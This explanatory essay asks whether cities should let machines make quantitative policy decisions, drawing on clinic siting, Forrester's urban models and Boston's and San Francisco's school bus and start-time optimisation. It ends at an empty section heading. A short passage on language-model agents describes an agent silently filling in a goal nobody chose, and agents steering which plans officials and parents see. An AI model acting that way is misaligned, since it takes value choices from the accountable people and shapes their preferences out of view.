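# Should cities let machines make quantitative policy decisions?

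## What it means to hand a city policy decision to a machine

A quantitative policy decision is a public choice whose options officials can describe and compare in numbers, such as where to build a clinic, what a parking permit costs, when schools open or how many restaurants each inspector visits in a month. City governments make such choices constantly, and planners have used computers for them since the 1960s. Delegation means giving a computer system some part of the choice. It ranges from a program that supplies a forecast officials are free to ignore to software that retimes traffic lights during rush hour without anyone's approval.

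### Siting a clinic

Bandung, in the Indonesian province of West Java, is a growing city of just under three million people with an uneven network of public health centres (*puskesmas*). For *Reducing healthcare access inequities in West Java through forecasting and location-allocation models*, Basri, Price and colleagues (2026) worked with the provincial health office on where new centres should go.

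Basri and colleagues first needed a population forecast, so they fitted a statistical model to the record from 1950 to 2015, checked it against the years 2016 to 2023 and ran it forward to 2045. Nobody had figures on how many people in each neighbourhood use a health centre, so they divided the city into two-kilometre squares, spread the forecast population over them according to present density, and applied a standard rate of use to estimate daily visits from each square. These estimates are less reliable than the neat grid makes them look. The 95 per cent interval for the 2045 population runs from 1.8 to 7.2 million, and Basri and colleagues call it a strong assumption that density will keep its present pattern until then. They consider the interval acceptable for long-term planning, which seems generous, because a network sized for the bottom of that range could serve only a quarter of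 the patients at the top.

Each option is a set of sites where centres could stand. Constraints rule some options out, since a centre can see only so many patients a day and every patient must have a centre to go to. To rank the rest, the planners need an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score, which the computer tries to maximise or minimise. Basri and colleagues wrote three. One scores a plan by how much of the demand lies within reach of a centre, and another by how long patients travel. The third combines the two using a weight, a number that sets how much one goal counts relative to the other. Planners can run all three and compare the maps, but the mathematics doesn't determine which formula is preferable, so the final choice stays with the health office.

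That preference can matter a great deal. *Two-Step Optimization for Spatial Accessibility Improvement*, a study of health care planning in rural China, lists four standard objectives for siting problems, three of which aim for efficiency. Only the fourth, which minimizes the longest journey, accounts for the most remote resident. A coverage formula scores a household one street beyond the limit the same as one ten kilometres beyond it.

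The constraints given to a machine can be as political as its objective. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health wants more than 2,000 comprehensive health posts, at 300,000 to 400,000 dollars each before staff and equipment, and can pay for only a fraction of them in any year. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool built for this programme, which maximises the number of people within two hours' walk of a post. On its own, that objective would favour densely settled districts. Each region can therefore set minimum shares for its districts, and the tool keeps as close to them as it can every year, because nobody knows the next year's budget. The tool can also start from sites that regional planners have already picked, for good local reasons or political ones, and look for improvements. Choo and colleagues present their findings as a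 proof of concept and say the findings are not official policy recommendations.

### Rules and cases

Choosing a site for a clinic is an example of policy design, because the city sets one plan that applies to everyone in the area. Whether a patient qualifies for free treatment there is a different kind of decision, which applies an existing rule to one person.

A mistake in a policy affects more people than a mistake in a single case, and it is harder to detect. A clerk who misreads a file harms one applicant, who can ask for a second look. But if the planners' table of travel times includes a bridge that floods every rainy season, everyone across the river is assigned to the wrong clinic, and no individual file contains an error. A resident who complains will hear, correctly, that the city applied the plan as written. Clerks' mistakes also tend to favour some applicants and harm others,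 whereas an error in a rule skews the result in the same direction for everyone it covers.

One advantage of a rule is that people can examine it in one place before it takes effect, and a single correction fixes it for everyone. The distinction between a rule and an individual decision is less clear when software handles the cases. If one program decides every application by the same formula, a fault in the formula can affect as many people as a bad rule, even though each decision concerns a single person.

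### The kinds of system

The simplest machine is a fixed formula, which a person writes and a computer carries out. For example, a formula might rank restaurants for inspection by adding a set number of points for each past violation and another set number for each month since the last visit. The person who chose those numbers made the policy, and anyone with the data can redo the calculation by hand.

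In optimisation, people write the objective function and the constraints, and the computer searches for the plan. The search is hard because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten clinic sites from a hundred candidates, and no known method finds the best plan quickly in every problem of this type. Programs therefore often settle for a good one. A common shortcut, the greedy algorithm, picks the site that reaches the most people, then repeatedly adds the site that reaches the most additional people. It works because each new clinic adds less when earlier clinics already serve some of the people it would reach. In a worked example by Choo and colleagues, on a grid of 25 squares, a third clinic would reach 18 people on its own but adds only 16, because an earlier clinic already serves the other two. Where gains shrink in this way and the only limit is the number of sites, mathematicians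 have proved that the greedy plan reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score. That guarantee doesn't cover anything residents care about that the formula leaves out.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. A traffic controller might lengthen a green light in a simulated rush hour, score better if the queues shrink, and adjust its behaviour over many thousands of repetitions. The method suits recurring decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. A city builds a clinic once, so the trial and error has to happen in a simulated city, and what the system learns is only as good as the simulation. The trained system is usually a neural network containing a large set of numbers, which are much harder to read than a points formula.

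A language-model agent is a program that generates text and is connected to tools such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a code interpreter. An official could ask it in ordinary English where the next three clinics should go, and it could collect the census tables, write and run an optimisation program, and draft the memo. The drawback is that the agent can also fill in whatever the request leaves out, including the objective, which a person has to type in before an optimiser will run. It can turn a request for "fair access" into a formula for average travel time without anyone having decided that fairness means a low average.

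City systems often combine several of these, usually with a simulator or forecasting model alongside to predict what each plan would do.

### Why cities

Land is scarce in a city, so a plot that holds a clinic cannot hold a school. What happens on one plot also affects its neighbours. Rob Kitchin, a geographer whom Samuel Greengard interviewed for Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a shopping mall, which changes traffic, congestion and the surrounding infrastructure. A company can often ignore such effects, but a city government is responsible for them. When many of them interact, few people can keep track of them unaided, which is a large part of a computer's appeal.

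Residents also cannot easily opt out. Someone who dislikes a bank's lending formula can try another bank, but escaping a zoning plan means giving up a home and perhaps a job and a school place. Sarah Williams of MIT notes in Greengard's piece that many American cities routed freeways through minority neighbourhoods in the 1960s. The people in the path could not choose a different plan. Some residents do move away over the years, but those with the least money are likely to find it hardest.

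City plans also last a long time. Barcelona's Eixample ("extension") district follows a design from 1859, which guided building from 1860 to 1953, according to Magrinyà in *Les propostes d'Ildefons Cerdà, 1854-1875*. Sardà (2018) points out in *Cerdà/Barcelona/Eixample* that the district's 800 blocks and 300,000 residents still match the design almost exactly. Everyone who approved the plan died before most of the people it would govern were born.

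### From Cerdà's grid to digital twins

The designer was Ildefons Cerdà, an engineer who began mapping the plain around Barcelona for the Ministry of Public Works in 1855 and published a statistical study of the city's working class a year later. In *General Theory of Urbanization* (1867), he coined the term "urbanization" and treated the building of cities as a science. He made his blocks square because the square expressed "mathematical equality, which is the equality of rights and interests, of justice itself", as the Museum of the City of New York quotes him. Cerdà could learn from surveys how people lived, but he also built into the street plan his own moral belief that equal blocks amount to justice.

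Computer models entered planning a century later. Batty (2001), in *Models in planning*, attributes their arrival as much to machines that could handle large data sets as to a deeper understanding of cities. Modellers built systems for San Francisco and Pittsburgh under a renewal programme of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Garry Brewer then wrote a book criticising both systems, and DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, found his criticisms incisive.

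The most ambitious claims came from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer and management professor who began working on cities in 1968 with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. His book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) reduced a city to nine quantities: three kinds of business, three of housing and three classes of people. Each rises or falls at a rate that depends on the others, and a computer simulates the changes over 250 years. As The Harvard Crimson (1971) described the model, premium housing becomes worker housing after about 30 years. After about 50 years, worker housing declines into housing for the "underemployed", which lasts another 50 before it becomes unfit or is replaced by new construction.

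Forrester (1971) makes the case for trusting such a model in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*. He argued that every law already rests on a model, because legislators act on a mental picture of the world, and that this picture is vague and shifts in mid-conversation. People usually describe the parts of a system correctly but misjudge how the parts interact, which a computer can trace without error. He applied this reasoning to four remedies for depressed inner cities (public jobs, training, federal aid and low-cost housing) and concluded that they ranged from useless to harmful. In his account, low-cost housing draws in poor people until they outnumber the jobs and occupies land that employers could have used, so he advised demolishing it.

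Rider (1972) published *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* with the RAND Corporation, whose analysts were also modelling New York's fire companies in that period. He started from Forrester's model and added the city's own figures on housing stock, rents and costs. He found that restricting construction and demolishing slums would indeed drive the poor out, by leaving them without adequate housing, but would do little for jobs or upward mobility, the benefits that were supposed to justify the policy.

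Forrester promised that a computer model would bring assumptions into the open, but Ulak (2023) argues in *Diagrammatic Abstractions* that his model hid them. Forrester gave no sources for his numbers, left out the suburbs, where much of the money was, and drew everything in identical black-and-white boxes. For example, he assumed that the poorest housing lasts 50 years, which gives a demolition rate of 2 per cent a year, and the diagram makes this demolition look like a natural process. Both positions have some merit. Rider could test the model because Forrester had written it down, and nobody can test a mayor's hunch that way, but it took a specialist to do it. HUD paid about 210,000 dollars in 1972 to try the model on Lowell, Massachusetts, but never extended the contract. Some of its staff distrusted the data, and by one participant's account the department had neither the time nor the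 inclination to study the model's usefulness.

In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which declared large-scale urban modeling a failure. He wrote that the models had met none of their builders' goals and, "like dinosaurs, collapsed rather than evolved". By his account, San Francisco had spent half a million dollars on a model that then cost too much to use. The mapping software of the 1980s and 1990s did not change this, since planners used it mostly for basic information and seldom to generate or compare plans. Batty (2014), *Can it Happen Again?*, asked whether the "smart cities" movement could fail in the same way. Today's planners have satellite images, street sensors and machine learning, and several cities now run digital twins, which are computer replicas used to test changes before they are built. These tools supply much of the data and computing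 power that the 1960s lacked, but planners still have to decide whose losses to accept, and better data does not settle that.

### Deciding well and having the right to decide

Rider's test bears on whether Forrester's model gave good advice. Events in Lowell also raised the question of who should decide city policy. Some months before the HUD grant, the city council had rejected a proposal to clear slum housing for a highway and commercial buildings. Residents had protested strongly because an earlier highway had displaced people in the next neighbourhood. When Forrester's group arrived, some saw its involvement as a pretext for reviving the proposal. In Ulak's reading, Forrester believed that his model should direct government policy in place of elected politicians, whose humanitarian impulses he considered short-sighted.

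Even if he had been right about jobs, that would not have entitled him or his computer to clear the houses. Doing so requires legitimacy, the standing that gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others. Lowell's councillors had it because residents had elected them and could remove them, and they would have had it even if their vote had been a mistake.

Whether a machine decides well and whether it may decide at all are separate questions, but people confuse them. An engineer might treat a system's better demand forecasts as a reason to let it choose sites in place of the planning office, while an opponent might assume its sites are bad because nobody elected it. The answers can affect each other. A good record is one reason a council might give for entrusting a task to a machine, and a council that knowingly relied on a worthless forecast would lose some of its claim to obedience.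 A city can test whether the machine decides well by checking its plans against outcomes and against the plans people would otherwise have made. Whether the machine may decide depends on who authorised it, within what limits, and what the people living under the plan can do if they object.

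## Separating calculation from social judgement within one decision

Planning a school timetable takes both arithmetic and social judgement. A computer can work out how many buses each timetable needs, but it takes social judgement to decide whether a cheaper timetable justifies putting five-year-olds on a bus at dawn. A social judgement is a decision about which goals count, how much each counts and whose losses are acceptable, made in a way one can defend to the people affected. Writers on computers and on planning have drawn the line between calculation and social judgement in different places.

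### Four places to draw the line

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He treated deciding as a computation, which a programmer can write down, and choosing as an act of judgement, which draws on a person's experience. He thought people should not give computers the work of a judge or a therapist, even if computers could one day do it, because their intelligence would remain alien to human concerns.

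Weizenbaum's distinction is hard to apply to work that looks like pure computation. A program that assigns pupils to bus stops has to trade the number of stops against the distance children walk, and somebody has to say how many extra metres of walking are acceptable to eliminate a stop. In Weizenbaum's terms that is a choice, but an engineer may set it as one parameter among dozens without thinking of it that way.

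Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that nobody can know in advance what computers are unfit to decide. He distinguished the right to decide from the ability to decide well, which he thought people could test. A track record is enough where standards are clear, as with a bettor who keeps picking winning horses. Where standards are fuzzy, as with a professor's grades, nobody can count the right and wrong answers, so the justification matters more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a medical program that recommended antibiotics and could show which of its roughly 200 rules it had used for a recommendation. Experts accepted its advice in 75 per cent of cases in a preliminary evaluation.

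Moor's one limit was that computers should never choose human values and goals. People would set the ends, and a competent machine could find the means. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this division is impossible, because values are intertwined with the way computers decide. Boston's system for assigning pupils to schools lends her some support. According to Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm "Diminished Integration" at Boston Schools, a Report Found*, the system shortened the average journey to school, which was one of its goals, but the schools still mirrored the city's racial and economic divisions. The researchers called the results "not alarming" given where the city had started. Still, a formula that favours short journeys in a segregated city will tend to keep neighbours together, which can reduce integration without anyone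 choosing to.

In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber classed social planning problems as "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of mathematics or chess. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people who disagree about the remedy usually disagree about what is wrong. It also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. This description fits much of city politics but fits bus routing poorly, although routing is also planning. Researchers compare routing methods on published standard problems, and most people would accept that a plan which gets every child to school on time with fewer buses is better. If a city treated all of school transport as wicked, it would still be drawing by hand the routes that a computer could calculate.

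Jane Jacobs, the journalist who campaigned against highway building and slum clearance in New York, argued in the last chapter of *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) that a city is a problem with dozens of quantities that all depend on one another. This makes it different from problems with only two or three quantities, and from those with so many independent ones, like the molecules in a gas, that averages describe them well. Whether people use a park, for example, depends on its design, who lives nearby and when they are out. Planners who relied on ratios and averages therefore missed how a neighbourhood worked, and she advised them to look for small, unaverage details instead.

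Interdependence alone is a poor reason to keep computers out of a decision, because much of their appeal is that they can keep track of it. Jacobs's warning about averages is more useful for judging a machine's plan, because a good average can hide a family whose mornings have become unmanageable.

### Five questions for each part

All four distinctions run into trouble when someone applies them to a whole policy, because most policies mix the two kinds of work. They are more useful as a source of questions about one part at a time. An official would first list the parts of the decision, such as the aims, the data, the weight on each aim, the search for a plan and its final adoption, and then ask of each part:

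- **Is the goal agreed?** People who all want "fair start times" may want different things, so the agreement has to survive a concrete example.
- **Can anyone check success?** A count of buses settles an argument about the number of buses. No count settles whether an hour of a teenager's sleep is worth an hour of a parent's wages.
- **Can the city reverse an error?** Staff can move a bus stop next week, but a parent who has given up a job to meet a new timetable may not get it back.
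- **Who loses?** The answer should name groups and the size of their losses, because an average conceals both.
- **Does the city owe the losers reasons?** It usually does when the loss is serious and the city could have placed it on someone else.

A machine can do most of the work on a part of a decision where people agree on the goal, staff can check the result and mistakes are easy to undo. If the goal is in dispute, the machine can still calculate each option's effects, but an accountable person has to choose. Where the city owes people reasons, telling them that their plan had the best score is not enough, because they can fairly ask why the scoring gave bus costs so much more weight than disruption to their mornings.

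### Boston's bus routes

In 2017, Boston's public schools tried using a machine for two parts of the same problem. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's billion-dollar budget, and ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing bus routes. The district held a competition, which a team from MIT won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains how the team's program works.

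The program first assigns each pupil to a stop within walking distance, minimising the number of stops plus a weight times the total distance walked. For a child who needs collection at home, the only permitted stop is the home. The program then plans trips for one school at a time. It starts a trip at a random stop and keeps inserting whichever stop adds the least time, until the bus is full or a child would have to ride too long. It repeats this many times to build a large pool of possible trips, then selects a small set that covers every stop.

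The MIT program keeps several plans for each school, rather than only the best one. One plan might use few buses on long trips, while another uses more buses on short trips, which frees each bus sooner to serve a second school. The program then selects one plan per school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible, and writes an itinerary for every bus. In experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues, choosing between just two plans per school for the whole system improved the result by 20 per cent over using each school's own best plan. Their method also outperformed competing methods on all but one of 52 test problems, although they had generated 20 of those themselves.

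The routes drawn by hand needed 650 buses, and the program found a plan with 530. To keep the transition smooth, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, the employees who used to draw the routes now adjust the program's plan because they know things it leaves out, such as where a 70-seat bus cannot turn round.

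School bus routing does well on most of the five questions. Nearly everyone wants children at school on time for less money, the district can count buses and minutes, and staff amend the routes by hand during the year. New routes still leave some people worse off. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reports that a school official in Lowell who was considering a similar study said it would upset some families. But a family with a badly placed stop has a specific complaint that staff can often resolve without reopening the whole plan.

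### Boston's start times

One bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times, so the timetable largely determines how many buses a district needs. Boston's timetable dated from 1990. Schools were supposed to rotate between starts of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 every five years, but nobody enforced the rotation. By 2017 about 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00, despite medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and Route Fifty reports that 30 per cent of black students started before 8:00, compared with 10 per cent of white students.

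The MIT team extended its program to choose start times. Recomputing every bus route for every possible timetable would have taken far too long, so the team used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. For any two schools and any two start times, the proxy measures how badly their bus trips fit together. Other goals enter as a penalty for starting a given school at a given time. In simplified form, the program tries to make this total as small as it can:

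*w*₁ × (bus cost) + *w*₂ × (teenagers starting before 8:00) + *w*₃ × (young children leaving after 4:00) + …

The weights (*w*) reflect the priorities of the people in charge. The program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

The district had consulted residents from 2016 and arrived at four aims. It wanted to have more high schools start after 8:00, have fewer elementary schools finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education pupils, and put the transport savings into classrooms, all equitably. It did not try to give each family its preferred start time. A survey had shown that families disagreed even within single schools, and Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses. They generated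 tens of thousands of possible trade-offs, and the district chose one.

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should optimise these criteria. The district then published the new start times for each school. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The district would save an estimated additional 12 to 18 million dollars a year. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour most parents wanted. Under the old timetable, even among white students only 39 per cent started in that hour.

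To achieve this, the district would have changed start times at 85 per cent of its schools, by a median of one hour. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, describes what followed. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15, and families had nine months to prepare. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". About two weeks after the vote, the district shelved the timetable but kept the bus routes.

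### Why the timetable failed

People who worked on the case or followed it closely disagree about the cause. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which Martin of the original MIT team wrote with Drossman and Jacquillat, says that stakeholders felt excluded, but the district had held 17 meetings and, with other outreach, reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. The Regulatory Review makes the more precise complaint that the consultation never showed families how their own hours might change or let them experiment with the model. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) adds that few parents understood that later high schools would mean earlier elementary schools.

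*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a paper on the project, attributes the opposition to the size of the change. The district's experience with bus routes supports this. It made less than half of the cut that the program had found possible, and the reform survived. It made no comparable concession on start times. None of the four aims was to keep schools near their existing hours, so, other things being equal, moving a school by two hours scored the same as moving it by ten minutes.

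A third explanation is that better-off families defended their advantage. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, at first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article against the plan. He changed his mind after the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protest. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that nearly everyone in it was white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 per cent. He came to think most people would have judged the new timetable better overall if they had known what it was for.

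However, a photograph of a protest mostly shows who has the time and confidence to attend one. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a Boston civil-rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexible lives and would find it harder to adjust. Privilege probably explains some of the outcry, but it can't explain that objection. The silence of other poor families reveals little about their views, since schools with more disadvantaged pupils had also returned fewer of the district's surveys.

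The remaining explanation is that the city presented a choice of values as a calculation. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" and resist special interests. But the community had agreed only on a list of aims, not on how many early mornings for small children were acceptable in exchange for later mornings for teenagers. Choosing the weights meant deciding that trade-off. Ito made a similar point in his original article when he told readers to blame the political process that had set the priorities, not the algorithm.

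Boston published only one plan, so nobody can cleanly separate these causes. The size of the change and the unsettled weights seem to explain the most, including why civil-rights groups opposed a plan meant to help the people they represent. Better meetings would have helped mainly by exposing both problems before the vote. A parent facing a 7:15 start would probably have objected just as strongly if an official had drawn up the timetable by hand.

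### San Francisco's timetable

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, another member of the Boston team, for help. California had passed a law forbidding high schools to start before 8:30 and middle schools before 8:00, and San Francisco's schools had as many as 18 start times. Delarue worked with Zhen Lian of Yale and with Martin. By April 2021 the district had a new timetable for all 133 schools, with starts at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, puts the transport savings at more than $5 million a year.

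This time the researchers deliberately replaced the detailed estimate of bus costs with a much simpler one, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. This let them produce a good timetable in tens of seconds, instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. They aimed for schedules that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget, and narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand. Officials then explored these in a Google spreadsheet, ticking boxes for the constraints they cared about and seeing which schedules remained. An official who wanted neighbouring elementary schools to finish together, so that teachers could train together, could immediately see what that would cost.

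Lian, presenting an earlier version of the work, called the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Policymakers know the aims and constraints but cannot solve the mathematical problem, and the researchers who can solve it don't know the policy. In Boston each new idea had to go through the researchers, whereas officials in San Francisco could test ideas without them and work out what they wanted by looking at real timetables.

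The comparison with Boston is imperfect. State law had already settled the most contested aim, since San Francisco could not keep its early high school start times whatever parents thought. Schools were also reopening after a year of online classes during the pandemic, so families had less of a routine to lose. It is also unclear how much residents took part. Drossman and colleagues list parents among the tools' users, but UVA Darden mentions only policymakers.

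INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff. Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on the survey, gives the number of responses as 6,304, which suggests that nearly 28,000 people were asked. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. African American families averaged 2.98, white families 3.24 and Asian families 3.41. Parents whose school got its first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those whose school got its second choice 2.73 and those whose school got its third 1.84. Jacobs would have looked first at the third-choice parents. San Francisco's timetable also left some people worse off, but it stayed in place.

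The same district has made less progress on school zones. In 2020 its board approved a policy under which families would apply to elementary schools within their own zone, but it did not set the boundaries. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer write in *Optimization Meets Participation* that this "deferred the difficult decisions" about trade-offs. In their simulations, dividing the city into six large zones reduces the number of high-poverty schools, while 18 small zones keep children closer to home but leave segregation about where it was. They have built interactive tools much like the ones for start times, but the district has postponed the zones beyond the 2026–27 school year because of what they call "district circumstances".

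### Judgement inside the calculation

Both cities divided a single policy between calculation and judgement. Boston kept the program's routes and dropped its timetable, although both came from the same team and concerned the same buses. San Francisco let a program search for timetables and left the selection to officials. A rule that gave transport to computers and education to people would not have helped either city. Boston has since used a program in a similar way. Bertsimas and Delarue report in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that the district used a simplified model to compare the costs of several scenarios before assigning special-education pupils to schools for summer 2021. They think a district is unlikely to adopt a purely mathematical plan in full.

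Calculation and social judgement can be hard to separate even within a single part of a decision. The MIT team had Boston's buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, although unloading may take only three minutes, so that traffic would make fewer children late. This margin is sensible engineering, but it also means earlier pickups, so some children lose sleep so that others miss less of their lessons. No school committee can vote on every such number. A workable test is to change the number, run the program again and see whether the losses move from one group to another. If they do, the people accountable for the policy should set the number.

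The first of the five questions can also mislead. Boston's committee could truthfully have answered that the goals were agreed, since it had just approved them unanimously. The disagreement only became visible once each school was given a start time. Asking people for their priorities in the abstract doesn't avoid this problem. When San Francisco's district surveyed parents about equity, excellence and access, a lawyer told Mission Local that he found the survey "completely opaque". People often need to see possible plans before they know what they want from one, so whoever chooses which plans they see has some influence over their answer.

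Language-model agents could increase that influence. Drossman and colleagues tested such agents on a small version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools and three start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. Other language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for its preferences. The agent found its simulated client's best timetable 17 per cent of the time in a single exchange, even when the client tried to explain everything at the outset, and 65 per cent of the time over a full conversation. But the clients' preferences were fixed before the first message, and each client spoke only for itself. The experiment therefore does not show how an agent's suggestions would affect a real principal's views, or what should happen when two principals want the same buses at the same hour.

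## Moral arguments for and against letting a machine decide

Suppose a city must close three of its forty fire stations to save money, and years of tests have convinced everyone that a program's plans leave residents safer than the fire department's own. May the city let the program decide which three to close? Boston and San Francisco never had to ask this question, because officials there kept the final choice. Philosophers and legal scholars have asked it directly, but often about courts and national governments, so some of their arguments apply to fire stations better than others.

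### Better results for residents

The simplest argument for delegation goes like this:

1. A city should adopt the policies that serve its residents best.
2. The program's policies serve residents better than the officials' policies.
3. Therefore the city should let the program decide.

Even people who worry about delegation accept that the second premise can be true. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher grants that software already predicts better than human experts in some fields. His example is understaffed tax agencies, which could use software to search financial records for signs of evasion.

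In *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Appel (2026) argues that New York should predict where reckless driving, overflowing rubbish and subway crowding will occur across the city and send services there early. He cites FireCast, a fire department program that ranked buildings by risk, using their age, vacancy, past violations and other data, and flagged about 15 per cent of them for inspectors. When a new version launched in 2013, officials reported that 16 per cent of fires were in buildings that inspectors had visited in the previous 90 days. Appel calls FireCast a proof of concept, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all buildings the inspectors had visited. A fire in a recently inspected building also means that the program picked the right building but the inspection failed to prevent the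 fire.

The argument is weakest at its last step. A city can use the program's plan without letting the program decide, because the council can look at the three stations and vote to close them. Residents then get the same fire service, and people they elected have made the choice. Appel also proposes this kind of use, presenting the data as a way for decision-makers to set priorities.

Better results therefore support letting a machine decide, rather than just advise, only when requiring human approval would make the results worse. Nobody can approve every traffic light change in time, for example, and people sometimes overrule good advice. Danaher cites chess, where top players can make poor partners for a computer because they are too inclined to second-guess it. A councillor might also reject advice to close a station because it is in her own ward.

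Philosophers also disagree about whether good results can make a decision-maker legitimate. Pure instrumentalists think only results matter, while pure proceduralists think only the way a decision is made matters. Danaher thinks both matter. He argues that if only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses would be acceptable whenever it made verdicts more accurate, and that if only procedure mattered, a respectful process would be acceptable even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

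### Consistency and corruption

Erman writes in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* that governments automate decisions mainly because they expect lower costs and greater consistency. The argument from consistency assumes that a city should treat like cases alike. Officials' decisions vary with their mood, their memory and who is asking, while a program applies the same formula every time and would therefore treat residents more equally. Danaher reports a stronger version from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who thinks limiting officials' discretion protects minorities. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it. Ito came to suspect something similar when he saw the photograph of the Boston protest.

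But a formula can also treat people consistently badly. Sanchez, Brenman and Ye (2024), in *The Ethical Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Urban Planning*, warn that a system inherits the gaps in its data when a census undercounts some groups or few of their members answer surveys. A fire program that used such data would underestimate the same neighbourhoods' needs every time it ran. Sanchez and colleagues add that definitions of fairness usually cannot all be met at once, so a plan that treats districts equally by one definition may fail another. Consistency also matters less for policy design than for individual cases, because there is only one plan. It becomes important when the city makes another plan, for instance if it closes three more stations five years later and residents ask why the criteria changed.

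In 2025, Albania's government named an AI system minister for public procurement, to resist corruption, it said. People can bribe and lobby officials because officials want money, votes and the goodwill of their friends. A program has no such motives, so if it chooses the fire stations, there should be nobody to bribe or lobby.

People would probably find new ways to influence a machine's decisions, because they would still choose the weights, buy the software and supply the data. New York's police department had this problem with CompStat, which its commissioner launched in 1994. Precinct commanders had to track crimes and defend their response at weekly meetings. Murders fell from 1,927 in 1993 to 673 in 2000, and criminologists still debate how much of the fall CompStat caused. Appel, who admires the system, acknowledges credible evidence that some precincts manipulated their figures.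 A fire captain would face the same temptation if the station's survival depended on the number of calls it recorded.

Corrupting a formula can be more profitable than corrupting an official, since one altered weight shifts every later decision. But if the city publishes the formula, the change leaves a trace, whereas a phone call to a councillor usually doesn't. Preventing corruption is therefore a much stronger argument for a simple published formula than for a neural network, in which nobody would spot the altered number. Plenty of lobbying is also honest, such as when residents tell the council that a level crossing often blocks the road from the next fire station. If the process were immune to lobbying, the council would miss what they know.

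### Machines compared with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that machines should be compared with existing government. Critics often compare them instead with an ideal official who is alert, impartial and candid about her reasons. Coglianese and Lai describe government as already running on human "algorithms", meaning both the workings of the brain and the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. They consider these arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones. Officials forget things, get tired and have biases. In a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Coglianese adds that people are susceptible to overpersuasion and that deciding in groups brings its own problems.

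One argument for letting machines decide is that a city can choose only among the decision-makers available to it, and all of them are flawed. A flaw in a machine therefore counts against using it only if officials do better on the same point. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) tell administrators that they need not guarantee a perfect system.

Coglianese and Lai want officials to consider, case by case, whether the task suits machine learning and whether the system would demonstrably improve on present practice. In The Regulatory Review, they also call for plans for accountability and for public participation in the system's design and oversight. A city would not meet these conditions if it bought the fire program because a neighbouring city had one.

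The comparison leaves out that officials can give reasons and answer for their decisions. If a councillor says she closed a station because it received few calls, residents can look up the calls, hold her to the same reason next time and vote her out, even though her real motives may be as hard to see as the inside of a neural network. Cities could also combine the two by having officials use a machine's plans. Even *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, which suggests that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than people do, warns that an automated state could be less empathic.

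Coglianese and Lai's approach is most useful for testing objections to machines. Governments already leave many decisions to bodies that few residents can influence or understand. Expert agencies set pollution limits, central banks set interest rates, and clerks apply points formulas whose origins have been forgotten. Anyone whose objection to a machine applies equally to these arrangements must either reject them too or explain why the machine is different.

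Some objections lose most of their force, and others keep it, when delegation is careful. In a careful form of delegation, an elected council adopts the fire program in a public vote, can read the reasons for each plan and can revoke the program.

### Systems that residents cannot follow

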